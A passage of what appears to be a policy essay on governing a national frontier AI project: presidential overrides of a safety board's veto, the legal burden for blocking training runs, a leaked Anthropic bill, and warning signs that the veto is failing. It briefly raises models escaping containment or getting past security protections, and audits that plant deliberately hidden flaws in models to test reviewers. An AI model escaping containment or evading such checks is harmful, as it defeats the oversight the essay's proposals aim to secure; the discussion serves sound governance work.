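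Hard stops are also more likely to survive where the president has little to gain by breaking them. Keeping the weights secret helps to win a race. A ban on the project's next training run would block its whole purpose, so a president would be much more tempted to evade the ban or ask Congress to abolish the board. The list of hard stops should therefore stay short. The one against connecting a model to weapons is the most likely to cause a fight, because the armed forces may want to do that.

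Training is hard to classify because engineers can delete a bad model only if it hasn't escaped or been stolen. One answer is to let the president override a refusal to train as long as independent inspectors have confirmed that the containment and security work. Without that confirmation, or if tests show that the model can get past these protections, the refusal would become a hard stop.

Congress would also have to decide how much the objector must prove. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

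That test protects companies from arbitrary officials, and a judge is harder to pressure than a board member. But a board could rarely meet it in time. If the board believed a run had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe at some unknown date, it would have good reason to refuse the run but could almost never prove that the danger was imminent. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the same difficulty about whistleblowers, who may have to show a "substantial and specific danger", and suggests that a reasonable belief should be enough. A safety board could use that lower standard, particularly if the president can override its mistakes.

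Amodei's November essay set a lower bar for government intervention than the leaked bill. Under his proposal, the government could use a defined administrative procedure to block both releases and internal training that posed an "unacceptable risk". The bill would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Lifland supports the blocking power but expects disputed judgements under any procedure, because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

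### Signs that the gate is failing

The override rate alone would be a poor guide to whether the veto still worked. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a specialised internal audit team, possibly under its own inspector general. That team could look for more specific signs of failure, though it would need to rule out an innocent explanation for each.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Staff draft the override before the board has voted | They prepare papers for both outcomes |
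| The president always signs on the first permitted day | Every case was urgent |
| The same reason appears in several overrides, with no new evidence | The circumstances really have not changed |
| Training runs cluster just below the size that needs approval | Smaller runs are now more efficient |
| The board stops refusing, although test results are no better | Engineers no longer propose the worst projects |
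| Technicians stop halting runs | The models have become easier to control |
| The project resumes work before the requested tests finish | A better test has already answered the question |
| Seats stay empty, or requests for documents go unanswered | The Senate or the security staff are slow |

An override justified by a rival's progress deserves particular attention, because the people who want to build faster have a motive to exaggerate the threat. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German progress had made the project less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the office that tracks foreign AI programmes to be separate from the teams building the model. The rules could require any override that cites a rival's progress to include that office's estimate.

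Auditors could also test the gate by giving the reviewers a model with a deliberately hidden flaw, without telling them which model it was, and recording whether they found the flaw and whether their warning reached the board intact. A drill could follow the warning all the way to the president. The State Department already rehearses sending urgent intelligence messages, which it aims to deliver in under ten minutes.
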